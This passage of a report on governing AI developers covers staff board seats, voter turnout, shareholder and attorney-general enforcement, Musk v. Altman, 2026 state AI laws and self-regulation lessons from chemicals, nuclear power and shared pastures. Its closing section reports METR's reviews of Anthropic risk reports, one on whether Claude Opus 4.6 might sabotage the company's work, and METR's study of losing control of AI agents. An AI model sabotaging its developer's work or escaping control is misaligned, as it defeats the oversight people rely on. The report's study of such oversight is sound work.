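Staff can alert an elected director to a problem only if somebody recognises it. OpenAI's staff didn't realise what the messages meant, so they might not have mentioned them to any director. Employees may also hesitate to speak to a colleague who still works for the same managers and could accidentally reveal their names. The elected director has a similar worry about promotion and pay. Confidential reporting and a rule that only the voters can remove an elected director would help.

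An elected director would also need permission to talk to voters. Some information is risky to share, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a listed company can break securities law by leaking news that affects its share price. But a director who can discuss nothing will soon know little more than the other directors. Heilman's idea of a small elected group bound by confidentiality could work here too. The director could take sensitive questions to, say, ten elected colleagues who already have access to the test results.

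The most serious objection to staff seats at AI developers is that staff have their own reasons to want a release. Many hold shares, and they can become rich from the company's success in a way that few factory workers do. A director elected by OpenAI's staff would probably have voted to bring Sam Altman back in 2023.

In the earlier invented example, suppose a staff director raises the board's chance of learning about a dangerous release from 60% to 80% but makes the board more reluctant to delay. The board would still stop more dangerous releases than before if its chance of acting on what it learns, originally 70%, stayed above 52.5% (0.6 × 0.7 ÷ 0.8). The staff director would have to sway the other directors a good deal to cancel out the benefit. One vote probably wouldn't do that on a board of eleven, but it could decide the result on a board of six or seven.

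### Low turnout and organised minorities

Elections make leaders answerable only to those who vote. Debian keeps unusually complete records, and Debian (2026) gives turnout for leadership elections since 1999.

| Year | Developers eligible to vote | Developers who voted | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 347 | 208 | 60% |
| 2007 | 1,036 | 482 | 47% |
| 2016 | 1,023 | 282 | 28% |
| 2021 | 1,018 | 455 | 45% |
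| 2026 | 1,039 | 347 | 33% |

Turnout fell partly because the electorate tripled between 1999 and 2026, while the number of voters grew more slowly. Interest also varies from year to year. In 2026 Sruthi Chandran was the only nominee, so many developers may have seen little reason to vote.

Turnout can be much lower where members do less of the work. Members elect the directors of the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), a nonprofit that runs a large archive of fan fiction. In the 2025 election, 14.5% of eligible members voted (2,197 of 15,138), down from 22.8% the year before (OTW, 2025).

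When few people vote, a small organised group can win. In a contest between two candidates at Debian's 2026 turnout, 174 votes would be enough to win, about 17% of all developers. At the fan-fiction nonprofit's turnout, it would take 1,099 votes, or 7% of the members. This doesn't mean anyone has captured either organisation, and a motivated minority may care more about the organisation's purpose than the members who don't vote.

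The problem would be far worse if an AI developer's users elected a director. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, and most would know nothing about the candidates. The company would have to decide whether free users could vote and how to stop people from voting through several accounts. A rival, a government or the developer itself could mobilise enough voters to choose the winner. Many users would also reasonably prefer a better model now to a safer one in six months. Staff would be more practical voters because the company knows who they are and they understand the work, but they have a financial stake in the company.

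### Proposals for AI companies

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposed in 2024 that worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic should have more say over decisions that managers usually make. It noted that technology companies often give employees shares but no formal way to influence decisions. A committee is easier to create than a board seat because it doesn't require changing who elects the directors, and it would let several people share the risk of objecting. But unless the board gave it binding powers, managers could ignore it, as Axon ignored its ethics advisers.

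Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 plan for an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund would require companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. The public's stake would come with votes and board seats, according to Gadget Review's *Bernie Sanders Wants You to Own Half of OpenAI*.

Owning half of the stock wouldn't automatically give the fund half of the control. At Anthropic, for example, the founders and the trust could still choose the directors. The law would have to specify which shares the fund received and how many directors it could choose.

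If the government appointed the fund's directors, they would be independent of the chief executive but would depend on the politicians in power, who might want faster progress to beat China or cheaper services before an election. The fund's investment would also gain value when the company sold more AI. If the profits paid for public services, the fund could face the same pressure to approve a release as employees who own shares.

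## Who can take legal action against a board that fails?

Few directors at AI developers face voters who are free to replace them, so the main outsiders who could hold them to account are judges and state officials. Those judges and officials can act only when someone with the right to bring a case does so, and the people a dangerous model might hurt usually don't have that right against the board.

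| Who can act | Against whom | Over what | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Directors, on the company's behalf | Failure to oversee a critical risk | They must show bad faith, not just carelessness |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation who own enough stock | Directors | Failure to balance profit against the public purpose | Almost any informed decision is lawful |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI's nonprofit and its company | Breaking the 2025 agreements or straying from the mission | Limited staff and political pressure |
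| Anthropic and its larger long-term shareholders | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Breaking the trust agreement | The trust is supposed to check these same people |
| State officials | The developer | Breaking a state AI safety law | Fines are tiny beside revenue |
| People whom a model harms | The developer, but not usually its directors | Their own injuries | They can sue only after the harm, and must prove its cause |

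### Shareholders and the duty to oversee

Shareholders who sue directors for missing a problem usually lose. The leading Delaware case is *Caremark* (1996), about a healthcare company that paid heavy penalties after its employees broke the law. Under the rule that grew out of it, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board and then monitor it. To win, a shareholder has to show that the directors made no such effort or knowingly ignored warnings.

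The claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages. The shareholder must also persuade the judge that the board couldn't fairly decide whether to sue its own members. Shareholders need specific facts for all this before they can question anyone under oath. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) write in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that the burden of getting past a motion to dismiss is generally high.

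*Marchand* is one of the cases that got past it. Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people and led to a recall of all the company's products, according to *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019). A shareholder inspected the company's records and found that its board had no committee on food safety. Managers had reported regularly on operations, but none of those reports dealt specifically with food safety (JD Supra). A lower court dismissed the suit because it thought the facts showed a weak reporting system, not a missing one. In June 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Ice cream was the company's only product, and the facts suggested that the board "made no effort" to monitor its safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical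 Subjects* (2019).

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. No committee on Boeing's board was responsible for the safety of its aircraft, and the judge let the shareholders' claim against the directors go ahead. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

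Shareholders have brought oversight claims more often since *Marchand*, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Red Flags and Caremark*. But the Blue Bell and Boeing cases both settled, so no court decided whether either board had broken its duty.

These cases give an AI developer's board a strong legal reason to set up a system for hearing about safety problems, such as a safety committee, but a much weaker one to make sure that the system works well. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a board safety committee, so a shareholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face attack would probably have to prove that they knew about the earlier warnings and ignored them. If staff never passed those warnings on, the directors would probably win.

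Shareholders also recover only what the company lost. If a model hurt thousands of outsiders and the company still made money, shareholders would have little to claim. Judges are reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen its losses on mortgages. Before 2026 almost no law dealt with the safety of AI models, so a judge could easily have seen a reckless release as another business risk that turned out badly.

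### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation's shareholders can also sue over how its directors balance profit against its public purpose. At an unlisted company, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $17 billion of stock. At a listed company, Delaware's statute requires only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At the price Anthropic's shares first traded at, about 18,000 shares would be enough, so its listing has made far more people eligible to sue.

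Anyone who sues would still have trouble winning. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors satisfy the law if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least one sensible person would approve. Directors could give profit a weight of only 20% and divide the rest between the public purpose and the people the company affects. By the same reasoning, they could give safety very little weight. Directors who failed this test would not normally have to pay damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

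OpenAI Group's charter is stricter on safety issues, because it lets directors consider only the mission. Fried and Reiter note that it also protects directors from liability for following this rule, so an investor could hardly sue over the board delaying a release for safety. An investor who thought a release came too early could argue that the directors had broken the rule, but the directors could answer that they sincerely believed the release would benefit humanity. Few investors would also spend millions of dollars on a lawsuit to slow down a company they own shares in.

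Other shareholders also have a limited power to remove OpenAI Group's directors without going to court. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Microsoft held about 36% of those shares when the restructuring took effect, enough to block a removal vote alone. The Foundation can also immediately replace the removed directors with people it chooses, so Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite".

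Delaware gives no similar claim to the people a company's public purpose is meant to help, for a practical reason. If anyone could sue over whether a board was benefiting humanity, directors would spend much of their time in court, often against plaintiffs who wanted opposite things. People whom a model injures can still sue the company for damages, but shareholders and insurers would bear the cost, and the directors who approved the release might lose nothing.

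### What the attorneys general can do at OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders, so state attorneys general act for the public. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring. According to Fried and Reiter, the attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, company directors who act against the mission. In principle, they can also intervene if the Safety and Security Committee neglects its job. The two offices agreed not to oppose the restructuring on certain conditions, so a serious breach could let them try to stop the new structure. They also have their ordinary powers over charities, such as asking a court to recover misused assets.

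Stopping the structure would be an extreme response to a minor breach, and it would hurt thousands of employees and investors who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that either office would do it over a late report or a missing staff member. Fried and Reiter also warn that attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to enforce the agreements. They cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who has noted that these offices are generally too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly.

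OpenAI could also try to change the terms. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general would then have to choose between the safety terms and a successful share sale. Such a sale would also make the Foundation's stake more valuable.

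Their response to OpenAI's first annual report will be an early sign of how firmly they mean to enforce the terms. California's open inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a more important test because it could establish what the committee knew. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

#### Directors who go too far

Fried and Reiter are at least as worried that directors whom investors can't remove will do too much. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that a board whose independent members chose their own successors would protect its social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in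 market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes. Unilever and the independent directors have fought each other in three legal cases.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where directors or trustees could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as a second failure, partly because safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had not acted. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

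### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement?

A trust's beneficiaries can ordinarily sue its trustees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal and has no particular beneficiaries. It isn't a charity, so it lacks the public supervision that comes with charitable status. The lawyers who helped design it wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers did not give the percentage or the period.

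If the trustees ignored a serious danger, only Anthropic or its investors could sue them. Both are more likely to sue the trustees for being too strict. Fried and Reiter think the trustees may balance the mission, profits and other interests however they wish, which would make even that suit difficult. Investors unhappy with the trust could use the supermajority failsafe instead.

The trustees can discipline directors by removing them, but they can be sure of removing only three of the seven. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone fills or empties the trust's fourth seat, and the founders are expected to control that committee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the AP that trustees who disagreed with the board might not be able to remove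 a majority.

Gadinis put more hope in the stock market listing, because investors will ask questions and a public company has to report more. Shareholders can also sue a listed company that misleads them, so a false claim about safety testing could become expensive. But these lawsuits protect people who bought shares, and they punish the company for misleading investors about a danger, not for creating the danger.

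### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most ambitious attempt so far by a private person to enforce an AI developer's mission. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the charity's work into a business, with Microsoft's help. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete, The Decoder (2026) reported.

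The trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI ended in Oakland, California, on 18 May 2026. A jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because Musk sued in 2024, the harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. He said he had grasped the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so involved in its early years should have known sooner.

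The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as Musk's lawyer stressed to the Daily Journal. Musk said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune (2026). An appeal had reached the Ninth Circuit by July, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), but it concerned a separate case in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

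Few people could have brought this case. Musk had given the charity a great deal of money, could pay for years of litigation, and owned a rival company that would benefit if OpenAI lost. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to "sabotage a competitor". A judge might also doubt that a competitor should speak for humanity, although a donor with less to gain might never have sued. The time limit is another obstacle to similar suits, because a company can drift from its mission gradually, and a donor who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline.

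### The rules that arrived in 2026

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, so private citizens can't bring a case. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics think OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, but these critics can only ask the state to act.

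New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

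The fines are small for companies of this size. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could frighten customers. The laws might also help shareholders who sue directors. Violating a safety framework can now be a breach of law, not just a bad business decision, so shareholders could more easily accuse directors of bad faith if they knew about a violation and did nothing.

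The federal government has relied on companies' promises. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed these dates might be embarrassed and displease the administration, but it would not be fined under the accord.

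Neither these laws nor the accord appears to specify who must sit on a developer's board or safety committee. The agreements with the attorneys general set some rules on membership, but only for OpenAI. They require most of OpenAI Group's board to be independent, and they bar the safety committee's chair and one other Foundation director from that board. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable agreement with a state, and nobody can sue their directors simply for putting the wrong people in charge of safety.

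## What makes self-regulation work without outside punishment?

The public largely depends on AI developers to keep safety promises that outsiders can hardly enforce. Chemical companies, nuclear plant owners and villagers who share a pasture have all tried to police themselves, with very different results.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans who viewed the industry unfavourably rose from 40% to 58%. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash compared several such codes and found that trade associations write them only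 in industries the public distrusts.

Members assessed their own progress and sent in a yearly report that their chief executive had to sign. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The code also let each company set its own targets, so a company could meet the pollution-prevention rule by phasing out a solvent or just by using less paper in its offices.

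King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of an industry code cut their pollution faster than other companies did. Many economists would expect such a code to fail, because companies with bad records can join to hide among better ones, and members can do very little after signing up. Other scholars thought embarrassment in front of peers, shared values and good advice could be enough to make it work.

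American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 factories, which belonged to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories. Raw totals would have been misleading, so the researchers adjusted them:

1. They weighted each chemical by how small a spill companies must report. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol.
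2. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit.
3. They subtracted this estimate from what the factory really emitted. A positive result meant that the factory was dirty for its size and branch.
4. They averaged the results across each company's factories, giving bigger factories more weight.

Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members in 1990, as were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. After that, members improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was 0.045 on the researchers' scale, about a ninth of the usual variation in improvement. The pattern was similar for total emissions. From 1990, non-members sped up their yearly cuts by about 11 percentage points and members by only about two.

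The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though this test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look more polluting. But none of the tests showed members improving faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years, and non-members contributed to that reduction.

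Responsible Care seemed to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after the industry's crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had its new self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that a code can make careless companies look like careful ones. AI developers' published safety frameworks carry the same risk if every developer has one and outsiders can't tell who follows theirs.

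### Adding outside auditors

The American Chemistry Council has required its members to get outside certification since 2005, and more than 250 companies are now in the programme. Independent auditors visit each company's headquarters and some of its factories, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

Third-party certification, the obvious remedy for what King and Lenox had found, made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions at members and non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect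 on how often accidents happened or how bad they were.

A likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its risks and improving, but don't limit its emissions. A company could therefore keep excellent records and still run a dirty factory. Members may also have made the easy improvements before 2005, leaving less for the audits to improve.

Some evidence from the programme's early years is in its favour. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents, which would be a cut of about 15% from the same starting point. The larger figure assumes that pressure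 from pollution regulators affected which companies joined but had no direct effect on accidents. This is debatable, because a company that expects inspectors may become more careful about everything.

However, the same two researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. A possible explanation for the contrast is that a company pays for much of an accident itself, in wrecked equipment and lost production, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from ordinary pollution. If so, voluntary rules at an AI developer would do more to prevent failures that embarrass the company or lose it customers than to prevent harm to strangers.

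### Which companies keep their promises

Under its self-policing programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since the mid-1990s reduced penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. Much of what they reported was minor, such as late paperwork.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied factories covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Factories were more likely to do so if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to improve.

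Short and Toffel explain the seemingly conflicting findings on surveillance and threats by arguing that companies can be genuinely motivated to obey the law, and that heavy-handed threats can weaken this motivation. A factory may treat a promise as its own if it volunteers, but may do only enough to avoid a penalty if it signs up under threat. Regular inspections remind managers that someone will notice if they slip. When rivals are inspected too, a careful company also has less reason to fear falling behind.

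Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their finding about poor performers is the most awkward for AI policy, because voluntary promises seem to do least at the companies that need them most. The study can't completely separate the effect of surveillance from other differences between factories, because regulators choose which factories to inspect.

### How nuclear power companies inspect one another

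In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel that President Jimmy Carter set up recommended a new safety body, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its first head was a retired admiral, because the US Navy had an outstanding safety record with its own reactors, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The power companies pay for INPO, and every company that runs a nuclear power station in the United States belongs to it. It works like this:

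1. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each power station. It includes engineers on loan from other power companies, who watch operators at work and talk to staff at every level.
2. INPO grades the station from 1 (the best) to 5 and discusses the result with the company's chief executive. It doesn't publish the grades.
3. The industry's chief executives see how each station did at a meeting they have to attend. Those whose stations did badly must explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it.
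4. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can go to its board of directors or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can close the station.

Executives seem to take these meetings seriously. Michael Morris, then head of the power company AEP, told reporters in 2010, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately" (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). A vice president at another company said that chief executives' peers challenged them on what they had done and how they would improve.

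Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the first detailed account of INPO and judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the nuclear industry's fear that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. Reactor owners also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because federal law requires all of them to help pay if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit is more than $150 million per reactor.

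Rees also described a case in which INPO's own pressure was not enough. INPO had urged Philadelphia Electric for years to improve its Peach Bottom station, with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the station after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent a scathing letter to the company and its directors, and the chairman and the president of Philadelphia Electric soon left. The letter gave the directors a well-informed, independent judgement of their managers. But by then the closed station was costing the company a great deal of money, which would have made any board more willing to listen.

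The industry's record improved, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because every company joined and the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Peer inspection can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid at one spot, even though both INPO and the regulator had visited for years.

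INPO and the regulator still work side by side. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *The United States of America Tenth National Report* in May 2026 for an international safety treaty, and the report includes a section by INPO on what the industry itself does. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that the regulator had closed one of the two plants.

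#### What the oil industry could copy

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission investigating the disaster looked at INPO as a model. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any similar body for oil would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough either.

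BP, which operated the well, also shows how a company can improve its safety figures without becoming safe. It reported that injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but in that time an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers. Investigators found that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, and gave much less attention to the hazards that could destroy a refinery. AI developers could make the same mistake by counting their chatbots' rude or inaccurate answers, which are frequent and easy to measure, and neglecting rare failures that could cause a disaster.

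### Shared pastures and Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied communities that share a resource such as a pasture, forest or irrigation canal. Each person gains by taking a little more, and if everyone does so they ruin it. Many scholars thought that only private ownership or government control could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed for generations, some of them for centuries, and drew out eight features of the ones that lasted:

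1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users organise themselves.
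8. In large systems, small groups manage local matters inside larger ones.

Under a 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who broke the rule and keep half the money. This gave the official a good reason to look for offenders, and neighbours could easily count cows.

Ostrom thought a small first penalty had advantages. It is lenient toward someone who breaks a rule in a bad year, and it shows everyone that the monitors notice. People are more willing to hold back when they are confident that others are holding back too. Those who keep breaking the rules face heavier penalties. In some Japanese villages, an offender might first owe the guards some sake, and the worst offenders could lose their rights to the shared land.

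Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 field studies that had tested these principles, directly or indirectly, and concluded that the evidence supported them well. They also split three of the principles in two, for example by separating monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. Responsible Care's auditors did the equivalent of monitoring the users but not the resource. At an AI developer, one inspector might check that staff ran the tests they had promised, while another examined whether the model was dangerous.

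The review is good evidence for the principles in small communities that depend on shared resources, but weaker evidence for large companies, because most of the studies concerned local groups of farmers, fishers or forest users. Critics had also argued that the principles leave out important influences, such as trust between neighbours and pressure from outside markets. Trust could explain both why a village has good rules and why people obey them.

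### The conditions that recur

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who sees the result | What a member can lose | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | The trade association | Membership, but nobody had | The trade association |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Outside auditors | The company and the association | Its certificate and membership | The trade association |
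| EPA self-policing | The company itself | The EPA | Lenient treatment | EPA inspectors and the courts |
| INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Standing with peers, money and possibly its chief executive | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Törbel's pasture | A village official | The neighbours | Money | The village |

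Responsible Care is the weakest case in the table, and adding outside auditors didn't fix it. INPO has expert inspectors too, but it also gives the results to people who can put pressure on a chief executive. Törbel needed no outside regulator, but its villagers could punish one another and suffered if the pasture failed. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge each company. There are too few cases to tell which condition matters most, and the successful arrangements had several at once.

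### Could AI developers do the same?

AI developers have one clear advantage over the chemical industry because only a handful of companies lead the field, and each would notice if another didn't take part. The largest already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety research and information about threats. It isn't publicly known to inspect, grade or penalise its members.

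Competition is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most American power companies were local monopolies and state officials set their prices, so an engineer who visited another company's plant couldn't take away its customers. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, named this limited competition as a reason for INPO's success. AI developers would be reluctant, with good reason, to let a rival's engineers examine their newest model. They could use independent inspectors, though most qualified people have ties to a developer.

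Competition does not necessarily undermine self-regulation that already works. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at American nuclear plants did not get worse after power companies sold them to owners who competed in electricity markets, and on some measures it improved. But a nuclear plant earns money by running without interruption, so its owner has a financial reason to maintain it well, whereas an AI developer can usually release a product sooner by skipping a month of testing.

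Developers that agreed to punish one another could also violate competition law, which often restricts how far companies in an industry can penalise a member for breaking a joint agreement. This is part of the reason the chemical association's board had so little control. If AI developers agreed to delay any model that failed a shared test, a court might see it as rivals agreeing to hold back their products. A government could remove this risk by approving the arrangement, but then the companies would be relying on outside help to regulate themselves.

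Ostrom's rising penalties would also be hard to copy. Suppose, as an invented example, that skipping a promised test lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $500 million, and that its peers have a 50% chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.5) to make keeping the promise more profitable. A small first fine would be far too low, and if the model did something irreversible, there would be no second offence to punish. Rising penalties make more sense for lapses that come well before a disaster, such as late test results or missing records, which are the kind INPO's teams look for.

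The villagers of Törbel lost their own grass if they let the pasture fail, whereas an AI developer's mistakes could mainly hurt outsiders. King and Lenox made a similar point about chemical companies that regulated themselves. These companies were protecting their shared reputation, not the air or water, so improving public opinion would serve them almost as well as cutting pollution. The risk that a serious AI accident might bring strict rules for every developer would give them a reason to watch one another. But an accident might also send the careless company's customers to its rivals, which would give the rivals less reason to prevent it.

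If AI developers had to share the bill for damage any one of them caused, as reactor owners do, each would have a financial reason to object when another took a risk. They could set this up themselves through a joint insurer, but a company that thought itself safer than the rest would be tempted to stay out. Reactor owners share the bill because a law requires them to.

INPO's access to directors is probably the easiest part of its system to copy. Developers could agree that an inspection team would send its findings on each company straight to that company's board, or to the trust or nonprofit above it. Directors would then get expert evidence without relying on the chief executive's goodwill or publishing anything that could help an attacker. Existing rules already allow a single board to commission its own inspection, though it couldn't compare the result with a rival's.

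## What have assessors, ratings and whistleblowers achieved at AI developers?

Outside assessors, rating groups and employees can find problems at an AI developer, but they can't fine it or stop a release. Their findings help only if managers fix the problems, directors hear about them and act, or a state official can use the findings in court.

### Assessors' first results

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Until autumn 2026, METR usually had much less access than an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. It often worked from a company's written argument that its models were safe.

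METR's comments have led Anthropic to revise its arguments about the risks of its models. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to change in the same way. Something similar happened in May with the section on AI doing AI research in another Anthropic report. After reading passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and asking more than two dozen questions, METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. These reviews improved Anthropic's written reasoning, but it is harder to tell whether they changed how the company trained or used its models.

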